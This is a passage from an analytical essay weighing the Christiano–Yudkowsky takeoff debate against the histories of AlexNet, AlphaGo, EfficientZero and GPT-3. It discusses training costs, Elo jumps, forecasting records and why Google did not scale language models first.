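AlexNet also had precursors that anyone could read about. In 2009 Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech. It worked so well that he told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, and the company refused. By 2011 a team at Microsoft had used deep networks to cut the errors in transcribing telephone conversations by about a third.

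The closest precursor came from Schmidhuber's group. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained convolutional networks on graphics cards and matched or beat the best published results on three sets of images. But the margins were small. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, their error rate was 19.5%, compared with the previous best of 20.4%. Later that year the group won a contest to recognise traffic signs, making about half as many errors as people did.

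That January 2011 paper contained nearly all of AlexNet's design. But Christiano prefers to judge by performance, and the method was only slightly ahead of its rivals on small pictures, so someone using his measure could easily have missed what would happen on a large collection. The paper did hint at it by calling these networks probably the best image recognisers available, "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size". ImageNet had been public for more than a year, yet nobody entered a deep network in the 2011 contest.

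Interest in deep learning was growing before the Toronto result. In 2012 LeCun, Hinton and Andrew Ng of Stanford ran a summer school on it at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. By November the subject was on the front page of the *New York Times* (IPAM, *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning*, 2012).

Companies moved just as quickly. Hinton and his two students set up a company with no products so that a larger one could buy it and hire them. They auctioned it in December 2012, and Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, then a small start-up, all bid. Google won with a bid of $44 million, nearly $15 million a person. Vision researchers switched too, and the vast majority of entries in the 2013 contest used deep convolutional networks. At least seven teams beat AlexNet's score that year.

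The auction shows that big companies could recognise the method's value once they had seen it work, but not that they were good at finding it. Any of the bidders except DeepMind, which was only two years old, could have run the same experiment earlier for a tiny fraction of what it offered in December. The market wasn't certain to supply the data and chips either. A mentor told Li that she had taken her idea "way too far", and the conference that accepted her ImageNet paper gave it a poster rather than a talk. Investors disliked Nvidia's spending on CUDA, and its share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008, though most share prices fell heavily that year.

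### How much earlier could it have happened?

The two readings differ on whether the gain was neglected or out of reach, and the answer depends on the date. Graphics card speeds allow a rough estimate. Training AlexNet took the equivalent of about 11 days on one card, split between two. Cireşan and colleagues found that their program ran two to three times faster on a 2010 card than on one from early 2009, and AlexNet's cards were slightly faster still. The estimate for 2007 is less certain because it relies on the chips' advertised speeds.

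| Date of the cards | Time to train one AlexNet on two cards |
|---|---|
| Late 2010 (those the team used) | 5 to 6 days |
| Early 2009 | 2 to 3 weeks |
| 2007 | 1 to 2 months |

A good graphics card cost around $500 in any of these years. A team has to train many networks before it gets one right. If it needed the equivalent of thirty full runs, ten 2009 cards could have done them in a little over three months for about $5,000, and twenty 2007 cards in nearly four months for about $10,000. The computers to hold the cards would have added to the cost, but the total would still have been less than a researcher's annual salary. Cireşan and colleagues found that ordinary processors were up to 60 times slower, and at that speed a single run on one machine would have taken nearly two years.

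The older cards also had less memory. AlexNet filled two three-gigabyte cards, and most earlier cards had one gigabyte or less. A team in 2009 would have had to shrink the network or split it among more cards, which was hard to program. A smaller network might have been good enough. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that halving the number of detectors in each layer raised the error by only 1.2 points, although even that version ran on a three-gigabyte card.

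Some of the tricks were new as well. Hinton and a student had published their work on the faster type of neuron in 2010, and dropout dated from 2012. In one test on small images, a network with the older type of neuron took six times as long to learn. At that ratio, the 2009 cards would have cost $30,000 instead of $5,000, which a company or a well-funded laboratory could still have afforded. Without dropout, the network would have memorised more of its training pictures and made more mistakes on new ones, though nobody can say exactly how many more. But when Krizhevsky and colleagues tested a network on the pictures from the 2010 contest, it got 17.0% wrong, 11 points better than that year's winner, so it could have done worse and still won. The neglect is also part of the reason these tricks came late, since a busier field would probably have found them sooner.

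Data was the tighter constraint. The Toronto team also trained a network on the autumn 2009 release of ImageNet and easily beat the best published result, so enough data existed by then. Before that, somebody would have had to pay for the labels. Li had three people check each picture, so a set the size of the contest's would have needed about 3.6 million checks. At five cents each, these would have cost $180,000, plus the cost of checking the many unsuitable pictures that were thrown out. A large company could have afforded this in 2007, but it would have had to bet a few hundred thousand dollars on a method that most experts thought was finished.

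A competent small team could probably have got a result nearly as good in 2010, using public data and a few thousand dollars' worth of graphics cards. A determined company might have managed it in 2008 or 2009. Before about 2007 it would have taken a supercomputer and a very expensive labelling project, and it is hard to call anyone foolish for not attempting that. The popular story that experts ignored a working method for a quarter of a century therefore overstates the period of neglect by about twenty years.

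A delay of two to four years can still be a serious failure if the attempt was cheap and the signs were good. In 2009 the signs were mixed, because convolutional networks had been reading cheques for over a decade and held records for recognizing handwritten digits and pictures of toys, but had not beaten other methods on ordinary photographs. If a proper attempt cost $200,000, including salaries, and success was worth the $44 million that Google later paid, the attempt was worth making if its chance of success was better than 1 in 220. Someone who knew the record of these networks should have put the chance far higher.

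That sum makes the inadequacy reading look stronger than it is in one respect. Google paid for three people, and a company that had funded the work could not have kept the idea to itself. The Toronto team published its code, and other groups caught up within a year. This is the problem Nelson described with basic research. Still, a company could expect some advantage from having the method first, and Google, Microsoft and Facebook all had enormous numbers of pictures to sort.

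AlexNet counts less against Christiano's forecast than against the view that informed people quickly try every promising idea that takes few resources to test. Only six teams entered the 2012 competition, and Christiano counts AlexNet among the prototypes that changed people's opinions very fast, before the industry grew up around them. AlexNet may count more against his claim that valuable problems attract many people. Many researchers were working on image recognition, including teams at Xerox, NEC and IBM, but nearly all of them were refining the same family of methods, so the number of researchers would have greatly overstated how well the field had been searched.

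The contest probably shortened the delay. A reviewer could reject LeCun's paper for using the wrong kind of method, but the ImageNet judges only counted errors, so three people could quickly prove their point even though most of the field disagreed with them. Microsoft, which already had expertise in convolutional networks in 2006 and used it on documents, won the 2015 contest with a convolutional network of 152 layers.

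## AlphaGo, AlphaZero and EfficientZero: jumps in thinly funded contests

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board. A player typically has about 250 legal moves to choose from and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. That makes roughly 10^360 possible games of Go and 10^123 of chess. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but in early 2015 the best Go programs were still only as good as strong amateurs.

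In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Yudkowsky often cites AlphaGo when arguing against people who expect gradual progress, so he and Christiano spent part of their September 2021 conversation working out how big the jump had been.

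They measured it in Elo ratings, which chess federations also use. If one player is rated d points above another, her expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. She should score 76% with a lead of 200 points, 91% with 400 and 99% with 800. Players who have never met can be compared through a common opponent. If A scores 91% against B, and B scores 91% against C, then A is rated 800 points above C.

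### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Earlier programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position, the program plays thousands of quick, partly random games to the end, and spends more of its time on the moves that win most often. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how DeepMind combined this search with convolutional networks, the kind AlexNet had made popular:

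1. They trained a "policy network" on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. It predicted the next move correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best system from any other group.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, adjusting its numbers to win more often instead of to imitate people.
3. The improved copy then played another 30 million games against itself. Using one position from each game, the team trained a "value network" to estimate which side would win.
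4. In a real game, the search concentrated on moves that the policy network rated as likely. It scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout. AlphaGo then played the move it had examined most.

Unlike Yudkowsky's machine with the missing gear, AlphaGo still played well with any one of its three parts removed. On a single computer it was rated 2,890, and its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, 2,177 without the playouts and 2,077 without the policy network. All of these ratings were higher than the 1,929 of Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program. The idea of a policy network was also older than AlphaGo. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create both AlexNet and AlphaGo, had co-written a 2008 paper on imitating Go experts with convolutional networks.

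In 2017 DeepMind trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero uses one network to judge both moves and positions, and it starts by playing at random. In each position, a search guided by the network usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network learns to match the search's choices and to predict the winner, which improves the next search. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee.

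The team also tested two changes to the network's design: merging the two networks, and using the "residual" layers from Microsoft's winning entry in the 2015 ImageNet contest. Each added about 600 points. So part of the jump in Go came from progress in image recognition, a much busier field.

Later that year AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, calls it the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

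### How far ahead of the trend?

The ratings below come from the two papers by Silver and colleagues. The last column divides each program's lead by 200 points, Christiano's estimate of how much Go programs improved per year before DeepMind.

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | – | – |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 6 |
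| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 1,810 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 2,929 | 15 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 3,256 | 16 |

Christiano first measured progress in handicap stones, the free moves a weaker player receives at the start of a game. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. By his count, the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones better than the programs of 2012, which was about what the trend predicted. DeepMind's best later system gained about eight more. That put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, and he attributed about three of those to extra computing power. He said he would grant a lead of "like 5 years" over the nearest competition.

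Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress in Go. He said Elo was the obvious choice, and suspected that somebody had searched the past for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. He asked what the history of chess programs would look like measured in pawn handicaps. He was also very surprised by the figure of eight stones, since he would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player could not beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine.

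Christiano replied that by a "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, about 230, and that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. This answers the charge of hindsight. But he then redid the sum directly in Elo and got a bigger jump:

- The new system was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress.
- Only five years had passed, so it was 11 years ahead of schedule.
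- At least two of those years came from the better hardware it used during play.
- Ratings based on self-play exaggerate large gaps, which brought his estimate down to between seven and nine years.

He later added a note that his best guess, all things considered, was ten years, and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

He may have understated the jump by starting from 2012. His 3,200 points closely match AlphaGo Zero's lead over Crazy Stone, but DeepMind had tested the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. If only two years had passed, the jump was 14 years, or 10 to 12 after his deductions. Even the reduced figure is well above the three to six years for AlexNet and about equal to the ten-year jump that AI Impacts was looking for.

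The deduction for self-play is harder to check. Suppose a new version beats the old one 76% of the time by exploiting one bad habit. It gains 200 points, even though it would do hardly any better against an opponent without that habit. Games against people offer an independent test. AlphaGo Master played leading professionals online and won all 60 games. A player who wins 95% of the time has only about a one-in-twenty chance of winning 60 in a row, and 95% corresponds to a lead of about 510 points. So Master was probably at least 500 points better than the professionals, but the games can't confirm the lead of well over 1,000 that its rating implies.

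### Bigger computers and a bigger team

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), written just before the Lee Sedol match, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that much of AlphaGo's lead came from spending. He reported that the largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. With one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly better than its rivals. Hardware alone raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, at least four years of progress at the old rate.

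DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook, which was building a Go program with neural networks at the same time, had one or two. A few amateurs wrote all the early Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Brundage adds that Facebook's program had gained two or three amateur ranks within months, and that another rival, Zen, had recently improved after its developers reportedly added neural networks. Others had therefore found the same general approach, but DeepMind got much further with it because it put in far more money and staff.

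Hardware explains less of AlphaGo Zero's lead, because AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol used 48.

Programmers had worked on chess much harder and for much longer than on Go. If effort makes progress smooth, the same method should have produced a much smaller jump in chess, and it did. In a match of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, as the blog post *truth from zero* (2017) reports. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points, compared with more than 3,000 in Go. AlphaZero was also much more selective, examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

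This is good evidence for Christiano, though the comparison has flaws. Strong chess players draw so often that even a large improvement may add few points, and chess programs may have been closer to perfect play. Yudkowsky also noted that DeepMind was trying to play chess with simpler, more general code more than to set a record.

Go is a poor example of inadequacy if that means investors missing a profit. Nobody was going to get rich by selling a slightly better Go program, so companies had little reason to hire 15 people to write one. Hardware and training methods were also much weaker before about 2012. Still, Christiano conceded that if AI's ability to improve AI rose the way AlphaZero's playing ability did, the change would be extremely fast. His forecast depends on AI research attracting far more money and effort than Go did.

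### What forecasters expected

Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. He had not disagreed, and he took AlphaGo's win as a lesson about how badly expert forecasters can do.

A reader of the 2021 debate checked the archives and found that on 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, the crowd at the forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of beating Lee Sedol. Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64%. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows that AlphaGo became the favourite on 9 February, a week after the question opened. The final forecast on the page, 98%, was made after the match had begun.

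Yudkowsky answered that anyone could forecast on these sites, while he was remembering the superforecasters. He linked to a Good Judgment Open discussion in which one user addresses another as a superforecaster and asks why he is so pessimistic. The forecaster had given AlphaGo a 10% chance of winning and then lowered it to 5%, because chess computers had taken nine years to get from beating an International Master to beating Garry Kasparov, and AlphaGo had five months. The other user replied that DeepMind would hardly have offered a $1 million prize and chosen such an early date if it expected to lose. The discussion shows that at least one skilled forecaster was badly wrong, but not what superforecasters as a group believed. In the public record, the crowd leaned towards AlphaGo.

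AlphaGo's earlier success was a bigger surprise. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade, but it took only two years. When a Metaculus user posted the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, but DeepMind had not announced it. One reader thought the forecasts showed that the January announcement was a surprise. He added that the question covered only 2016, so a forecaster who doubted it would happen that year might still have expected a breakthrough soon afterwards.

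Some experts had expected a shorter wait. Brundage reports that in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was a year too early. About a year before the match, Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, predicted it would take five years at most. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, thought it would take ten. Bostrom's date and Coulom's both support Yudkowsky's claim that AlphaGo came early. His story about the superforecasters is much weaker evidence, because people who had seen the Fan Hui result mostly adjusted quickly.

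### EfficientZero

EfficientZero, the Atari program that Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed in November 2021, came from a team mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yudkowsky thought the program might be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI.

EfficientZero was based on MuZero, a DeepMind program that extended AlphaZero's method to situations where nobody tells it the rules. MuZero turns what it sees into a list of numbers, learns how its own actions will change that list, and searches through imagined futures. It can learn Atari video games as well as board games, but needs an enormous amount of practice. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, made three changes so that it could learn from less:

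- **Richer feedback.** MuZero learned only from rewards, estimates of future success and the moves its search preferred. EfficientZero also compares its prediction of the next screen with the real one, both in the form of its internal list. The list has at least a few hundred numbers, so every moment of play teaches it much more.
- **Totals instead of exact timing.** In the tennis-like game Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say on exactly which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps, so small errors in timing matter less.
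- **Corrections to old experience.** A recorded game shows what happened when the program played worse than it does now. EfficientZero uses its model of the game to update the lessons it draws from such records.

The team tested EfficientZero on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows a program about two hours of play per game. It averaged 194% of the human score, with a median of 109%. The best earlier program had averaged about 70%, with a median of about 41%. DeepMind's DQN had needed 500 times as much play to reach similar scores.

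Yudkowsky thought the improvement should be measured by how much more practice the earlier method would need to do as well, not by a ratio of scores. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that the more efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as much, and Christiano suspected the true figure was higher. The improvement mattered to Yudkowsky because he saw the line of research behind MuZero as central to the pursuit of general AI, and DeepMind had put substantial effort into it. Yet a small outside team had beaten DeepMind's program by a wide margin.

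It had done so partly with an existing idea. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, called the richer feedback "a super obvious thing to do" and said people were discussing it around 2018. She couldn't see why DeepMind had not tried it. Shah, who worked there, speculated that the richer feedback might make the program worse at board games, and that DeepMind wanted one method for everything.

Christiano replied that the record on this benchmark belonged to SPR, a program that a much smaller academic group had published in 2020, and that MuZero had never held it. SPR already learned by predicting its own future internal states, but did not search ahead as MuZero did. Ye and colleagues describe their first change as quite similar to SPR. Christiano thought that just combining the two earlier methods would have beaten the record comfortably, and that few academics had tried because MuZero's search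 is hard to program. People had worked on the benchmark for only about two years. He guessed that the amount of practice needed had fallen by a factor of four in one year, two in the next and four in the third, so he considered the latest gain fast but not astonishing.

He said he would have been more surprised if DeepMind had already spent as much effort on this problem as the Tsinghua team and got nowhere, because he would then have given a new project of the same size only a 10% to 20% chance of big progress. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, then raised a better objection than the size of the jump. DeepMind believed that learning from less data and playing Atari were both steps towards general AI. If a laboratory aiming directly at general AI had neglected such a step, Christiano could not assume that people would work hard on everything that leads there. Christiano answered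 that learning Atari in two hours was not an interesting problem, and that DeepMind had published only two blog posts about Atari in four years.

EfficientZero is a better example of a neglected gain than AlphaGo. The parts were public and the test was cheap, but people who might have combined them did not do so for a year or more. Still, the delay was short and the benefit was small. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the work to continuous control, the kind of problem involved in moving a robot's joints, but the leading AI systems of 2026 grew out of language models. The gain that DeepMind missed was therefore not in the line of research that mattered most over the following five years.

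### Is "few people were trying" a fair defence?

Christiano explains both jumps by saying that the field was small. This explanation would be worthless if he could give it for every jump, and Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had to "either defy or excuse" results like EfficientZero. For Go, at least, there is evidence of neglect that doesn't depend on the result. The teams were tiny, and the same method gained far less in chess, where people had tried much harder.

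AlphaFold 2 is harder to explain this way. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years because a protein's shape helps determine what it does. About a hundred groups regularly entered a contest on this problem, held every two years. In 2018 DeepMind's first AlphaFold won with a median score of about 59 out of 100 on the hardest proteins, and the next two teams scored about 52. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins and about 92 overall, where around 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. Christiano could answer that these were mostly small academic groups and that no company had spent heavily on the problem. But that changes the test from how many people were trying to how much money they had, and unless someone fixes the test in advance, a defender can always choose whichever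 measure makes the effort look smaller.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that most of the AI benchmarks in a graph he had posted earlier were unprofitable too. The graph had seemed to favour Christiano because the benchmarks had improved steadily. But if Christiano doesn't count jumps on unprofitable benchmarks against his view, he shouldn't count steady progress on them as support. Christiano replied only that most things people work on a lot improve gradually. Yudkowsky's point seems right as far as it goes. If Christiano sets aside the small fields, he loses much of the AI record before 2021 as evidence and has to rely more on the history of other industries.

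He can still treat these jumps as some evidence, because he expects them to be uncommon even in small fields. Suppose he gives a jump like EfficientZero a 10% chance on any one small benchmark, and Yudkowsky gives it 30%. Each jump then shifts the odds towards Yudkowsky's view by a factor of three. Each benchmark without a jump shifts them back by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so five of those more than cancel one jump. To use EfficientZero as evidence, Yudkowsky would need to state his own odds and also count the benchmarks without a jump.

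Small fields make Christiano's view hard to test early, though it is still falsifiable. Go and Atari attracted far less effort than the language modelling of 2021, which Christiano used as his yardstick, so neither could test the assumption his view depends on, that many people will be working on the decisive research. He and Yudkowsky could still compare their odds on ordinary benchmarks before the results came in, as they did for when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

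## GPT-3: who was willing to scale language models

Nearly all the language models that Christiano used as his yardstick in 2021 were based on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers invented and published in June 2017. Google also owned an enormous amount of AI hardware. But OpenAI, a much smaller laboratory, used the design to train GPT-3 in 2020, when the largest comparable model was about a tenth of its size.

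### What the transformer changed

A language model learns by guessing the next word of a text, or the next piece of a long word. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to pay for labels as Li did for ImageNet. Before 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. Information about early words tends to fade from the summary. The network also can't start on the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth, so much of a graphics card sits idle.

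The transformer has no running summary. Each word draws directly on the words before it, through a calculation called attention. In the sentence "The nurse put down the kettle because it was hot", the network handles the word "it" roughly as follows:

1. It turns "it" into a list of numbers called a query, which represents the information that word needs. It turns each earlier word into a key, which represents what that word can offer, and a value, which holds the information itself.
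2. It multiplies the query by each key to score how well they match, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. "Kettle" might get 0.8 and "nurse" 0.1, with the other words sharing the rest.
3. It adds up the values in those proportions, so the new numbers for "it" are mostly about the kettle.
4. It repeats this in layer after layer. GPT-3 has 96 of them.

During training the whole text is already there, so within each layer the network can do these sums for every word at once. That suits graphics cards and TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A laboratory could now process far more text in a week on the same hardware, and training a much bigger network became mainly a question of money. Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that the transformer's advantage was mostly this efficiency, and that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, at much greater expense.

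### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

| Model | Organisation | Announced | Adjustable numbers | Estimated cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | $30,000 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | $500,000 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | $250,000 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | $5 million |

The GPT-3 figure is Branwen's, based on list prices for rented chips. The others come from applying the same price to rough estimates of each model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. GPT-2's is the least certain, because OpenAI didn't say how long it trained the model. T5 cost more than the larger Turing-NLG because Google trained it on about six times as much text. None of the figures includes salaries or failed experiments.

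GPT-2 could write convincing paragraphs. With GPT-3, a user could type two or three examples of a task, such as English phrases with their French translations, and the model would continue the pattern without further training. It could also unscramble anagrams and do simple sums this way, though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

GPT-3's increase in size was less of a break from the trend than it looks. The record size for a language model had grown elevenfold in the year between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG. At that rate, the next tenfold increase would have taken nearly another year. It took three and a half months, which put GPT-3 about eight months ahead of the trend. Its training compute was only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which Google's DeepMind had trained to play Go two and a half years earlier.

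### "They lack a vision"

Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* is the fullest statement of the inadequacy reading. The hypothesis is that simple networks become more intelligent as they get bigger and train on more data, without needing many new ideas. Branwen thought that Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had the staff, chips and budget to test this, but wrote that they "lack a vision". In his view, Google Brain was too concerned with products. He thought DeepMind expected to build general intelligence one component at a time, somewhat like the brain's separate regions, and would spend heavily on a component only after finding the right algorithm for it.

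Branwen wrote that OpenAI was betting it knew "an important truth which is a secret". This is a secret in Thiel's sense, since the evidence was public. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had shown in 2017 that error fell predictably as networks were trained on more data. In January 2020 OpenAI published its own scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. The split of compute it recommended between size and data later turned out to be wrong. Few people were prepared to spend millions of dollars acting on these results. Five months after GPT-3 appeared, Branwen could not find a comparable model from anyone else that was bigger than Turing-NLG.

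Google could easily have afforded the experiment. Its parent company spent about $26 billion on research and development in 2019, roughly five thousand times the cost of computing for GPT-3's final training run. The full project cost more than that run, but even if it cost ten times as much, it would have been only about 0.2% of that year's research budget.

In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a transcript from the same series as the debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky says that Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, had made something like an advance prediction of GPT-3's success. He counts this as some evidence for Amodei's view of AI, which he thinks is close to Christiano's. GPT-3 is therefore an awkward example for Yudkowsky. It suggests that rich institutions neglected a cheap and promising experiment, as his theory of inadequacy allows, but the neglected idea was to make an existing design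 bigger, and he expected real understanding to need something more.

### Twenty colleagues

David Luan led engineering at OpenAI and later ran Google's work on large language models. In a 2024 Latent Space interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he remembers waking up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3 because he assumed Google would get there first. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had been talking about trillion-parameter models since 2017.

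When Luan moved to Google, he learned why it hadn't scaled up language models as OpenAI had. Researchers at Google Brain used credits to buy time on chips, at prices that depended on demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work. OpenAI's managers, by contrast, chose a few large projects and moved people and chips to whichever ones were succeeding. Luan thinks Google would have "destroyed us" at OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its TPUs.

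This explanation differs from Branwen's. Google had people who believed in scale, but its rules required them to win over many sceptics who were busy with their own papers. No researcher could change these rules alone, so the situation resembles the traps that Yudkowsky describes. It also resembles the Indian textile mills, because the people in charge could have changed the rules at any time.

The desire for prestige also discouraged scaling. Luan helped write the GPT-2 paper, which described the model in about a paragraph because it was a standard transformer. He and his colleague Alec Radford expected the field's senior figures to complain that the paper contained nothing new. Researchers who needed their approval had a good reason to work on something cleverer and smaller.

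Two of Google's leaders have accepted much of this. Jeff Dean, who co-founded Google Brain, told Latent Space in February 2026 that he "somewhat" agreed with Luan. He had argued in a one-page memo that Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources", which led to Gemini, the company's combined effort. The separate projects he mentions include DeepMind's Chinchilla and Flamingo, both from 2022, so Google was still dividing its chips and best researchers two years after GPT-3. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) said in *Google Origins and AI Futures* that the company "underinvested" after the transformer paper and didn't take it as seriously as it should have. He said Google was also "too scared" to offer chatbots to the public because they say dumb things.

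All three spoke after ChatGPT had shown what the technology could be worth, when it was easy to call Google's earlier decisions a blunder. Luan was also promoting his own new company. But Dean and Brin had little to gain by admitting a mistake, and they agree with Luan on the main point, that Google could have pushed much harder.

### Why a sensible company might have waited

Before May 2020 nobody knew that the curve would continue as far as GPT-3. Branwen himself had thought results from Turing-NLG, T5 and other large models showed that the returns to size were starting to shrink. He expected that it might be hard to justify going beyond about 100 billion parameters. If the most enthusiastic outside observer thought this, a research director at Google could reasonably have thought so too.

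Lower prediction error also did not guarantee a more useful model. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* points out that the usual argument for building still larger models rested on one observation, that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. Even that observation was not yet available in 2019.

Revenue was also slow to arrive. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, but press reports put its revenue for all of 2022 at only about $30 million and its losses at more than $500 million. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano similarly guesses that Codex's revenue will start at less than $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Google already had an extremely profitable search engine and a reputation to protect, so a chatbot that invented facts could hurt it much more than it would hurt OpenAI.

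Falling computing costs were a poor reason for Google to wait. Branwen cites an estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. At that rate, waiting 16 months would have cut the cost of training Google's own GPT-3 from $5 million to $2.5 million. That saving was negligible for Google, while the delay might have mattered a lot.

The companies' different positions explain this better. OpenAI could not match DeepMind's budget or headcount, so it would probably have lost by copying DeepMind's approach. A risky bet on scale gave it a chance, and Branwen thought OpenAI would have no regrets if the bet failed. DeepMind had secure funding and a plan it believed in. Each laboratory may have made a sensible choice for itself. The market as a whole also did part of what Christiano would expect, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, after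 Luan had demonstrated GPT-2 to Microsoft's executives.

This is a better defence of DeepMind's strategy than of Google's parent company, Alphabet. With thousands of researchers, Alphabet could test one theory of intelligence for a tiny part of its budget without giving up the other. Its managers didn't need to be confident that GPT-3 would succeed, only to think the chance was worth a few million dollars. They already had Shazeer, the hardware and OpenAI's published curves.

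### A smooth curve and sudden abilities

OpenAI found that the prediction error of its best models followed the formula 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is the training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore reduces the error by about 10%. GPT-3's error was close to what the trend from smaller models predicted.

For a more intuitive measure, GPT-2 was on average about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. GPT-3 was choosing among about six. That is a drop in error of about a quarter. (*The Scaling Hypothesis* puts it at about half, but it states the two models' errors in different units.)

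Users saw a program that could suddenly do new things, rather than one that was 25% better. For example, in OpenAI's own tests, a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full version got about 80%.

Branwen explains how a small change in average error can hide a large change in ability. Suppose a model has to choose between "he" and "she" in a sentence of seventy characters. If it guesses at random, it is missing one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Averaged over the sentence, that is about 0.014 bits per character, too little to notice in a total of one or two bits per character. Yet any reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once. Models learn spelling and common phrases first, so as they improve, more of the remaining error comes from matters like who is alive, what caused what, and whether an argument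 follows.

He also suggests why the ability to do arithmetic might appear late. A small model can lower its error by memorising common sums. But there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and a table of all their sums would take up much of the network. With enough examples, a general method of adding can predict the answers while taking up less of it, and the model may switch to that method fairly quickly.

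*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford, argues for a simpler explanation, that many of the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and is marked right only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time gets the whole answer right 0.6^5, or 8%, of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets 59%. A steady improvement in skill can therefore produce a sharp rise in the score. When Schaeffer and his colleagues marked GPT-3's sums by how many digits were wrong, most of the suddenness disappeared. In a large collection of language tasks, they also found that over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

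The jumps still matter, because the harsh score is often the one that matters to a user. A bank can't use a sum with one wrong digit, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Harsh scoring also doesn't explain every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2024 that on some tests, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit.

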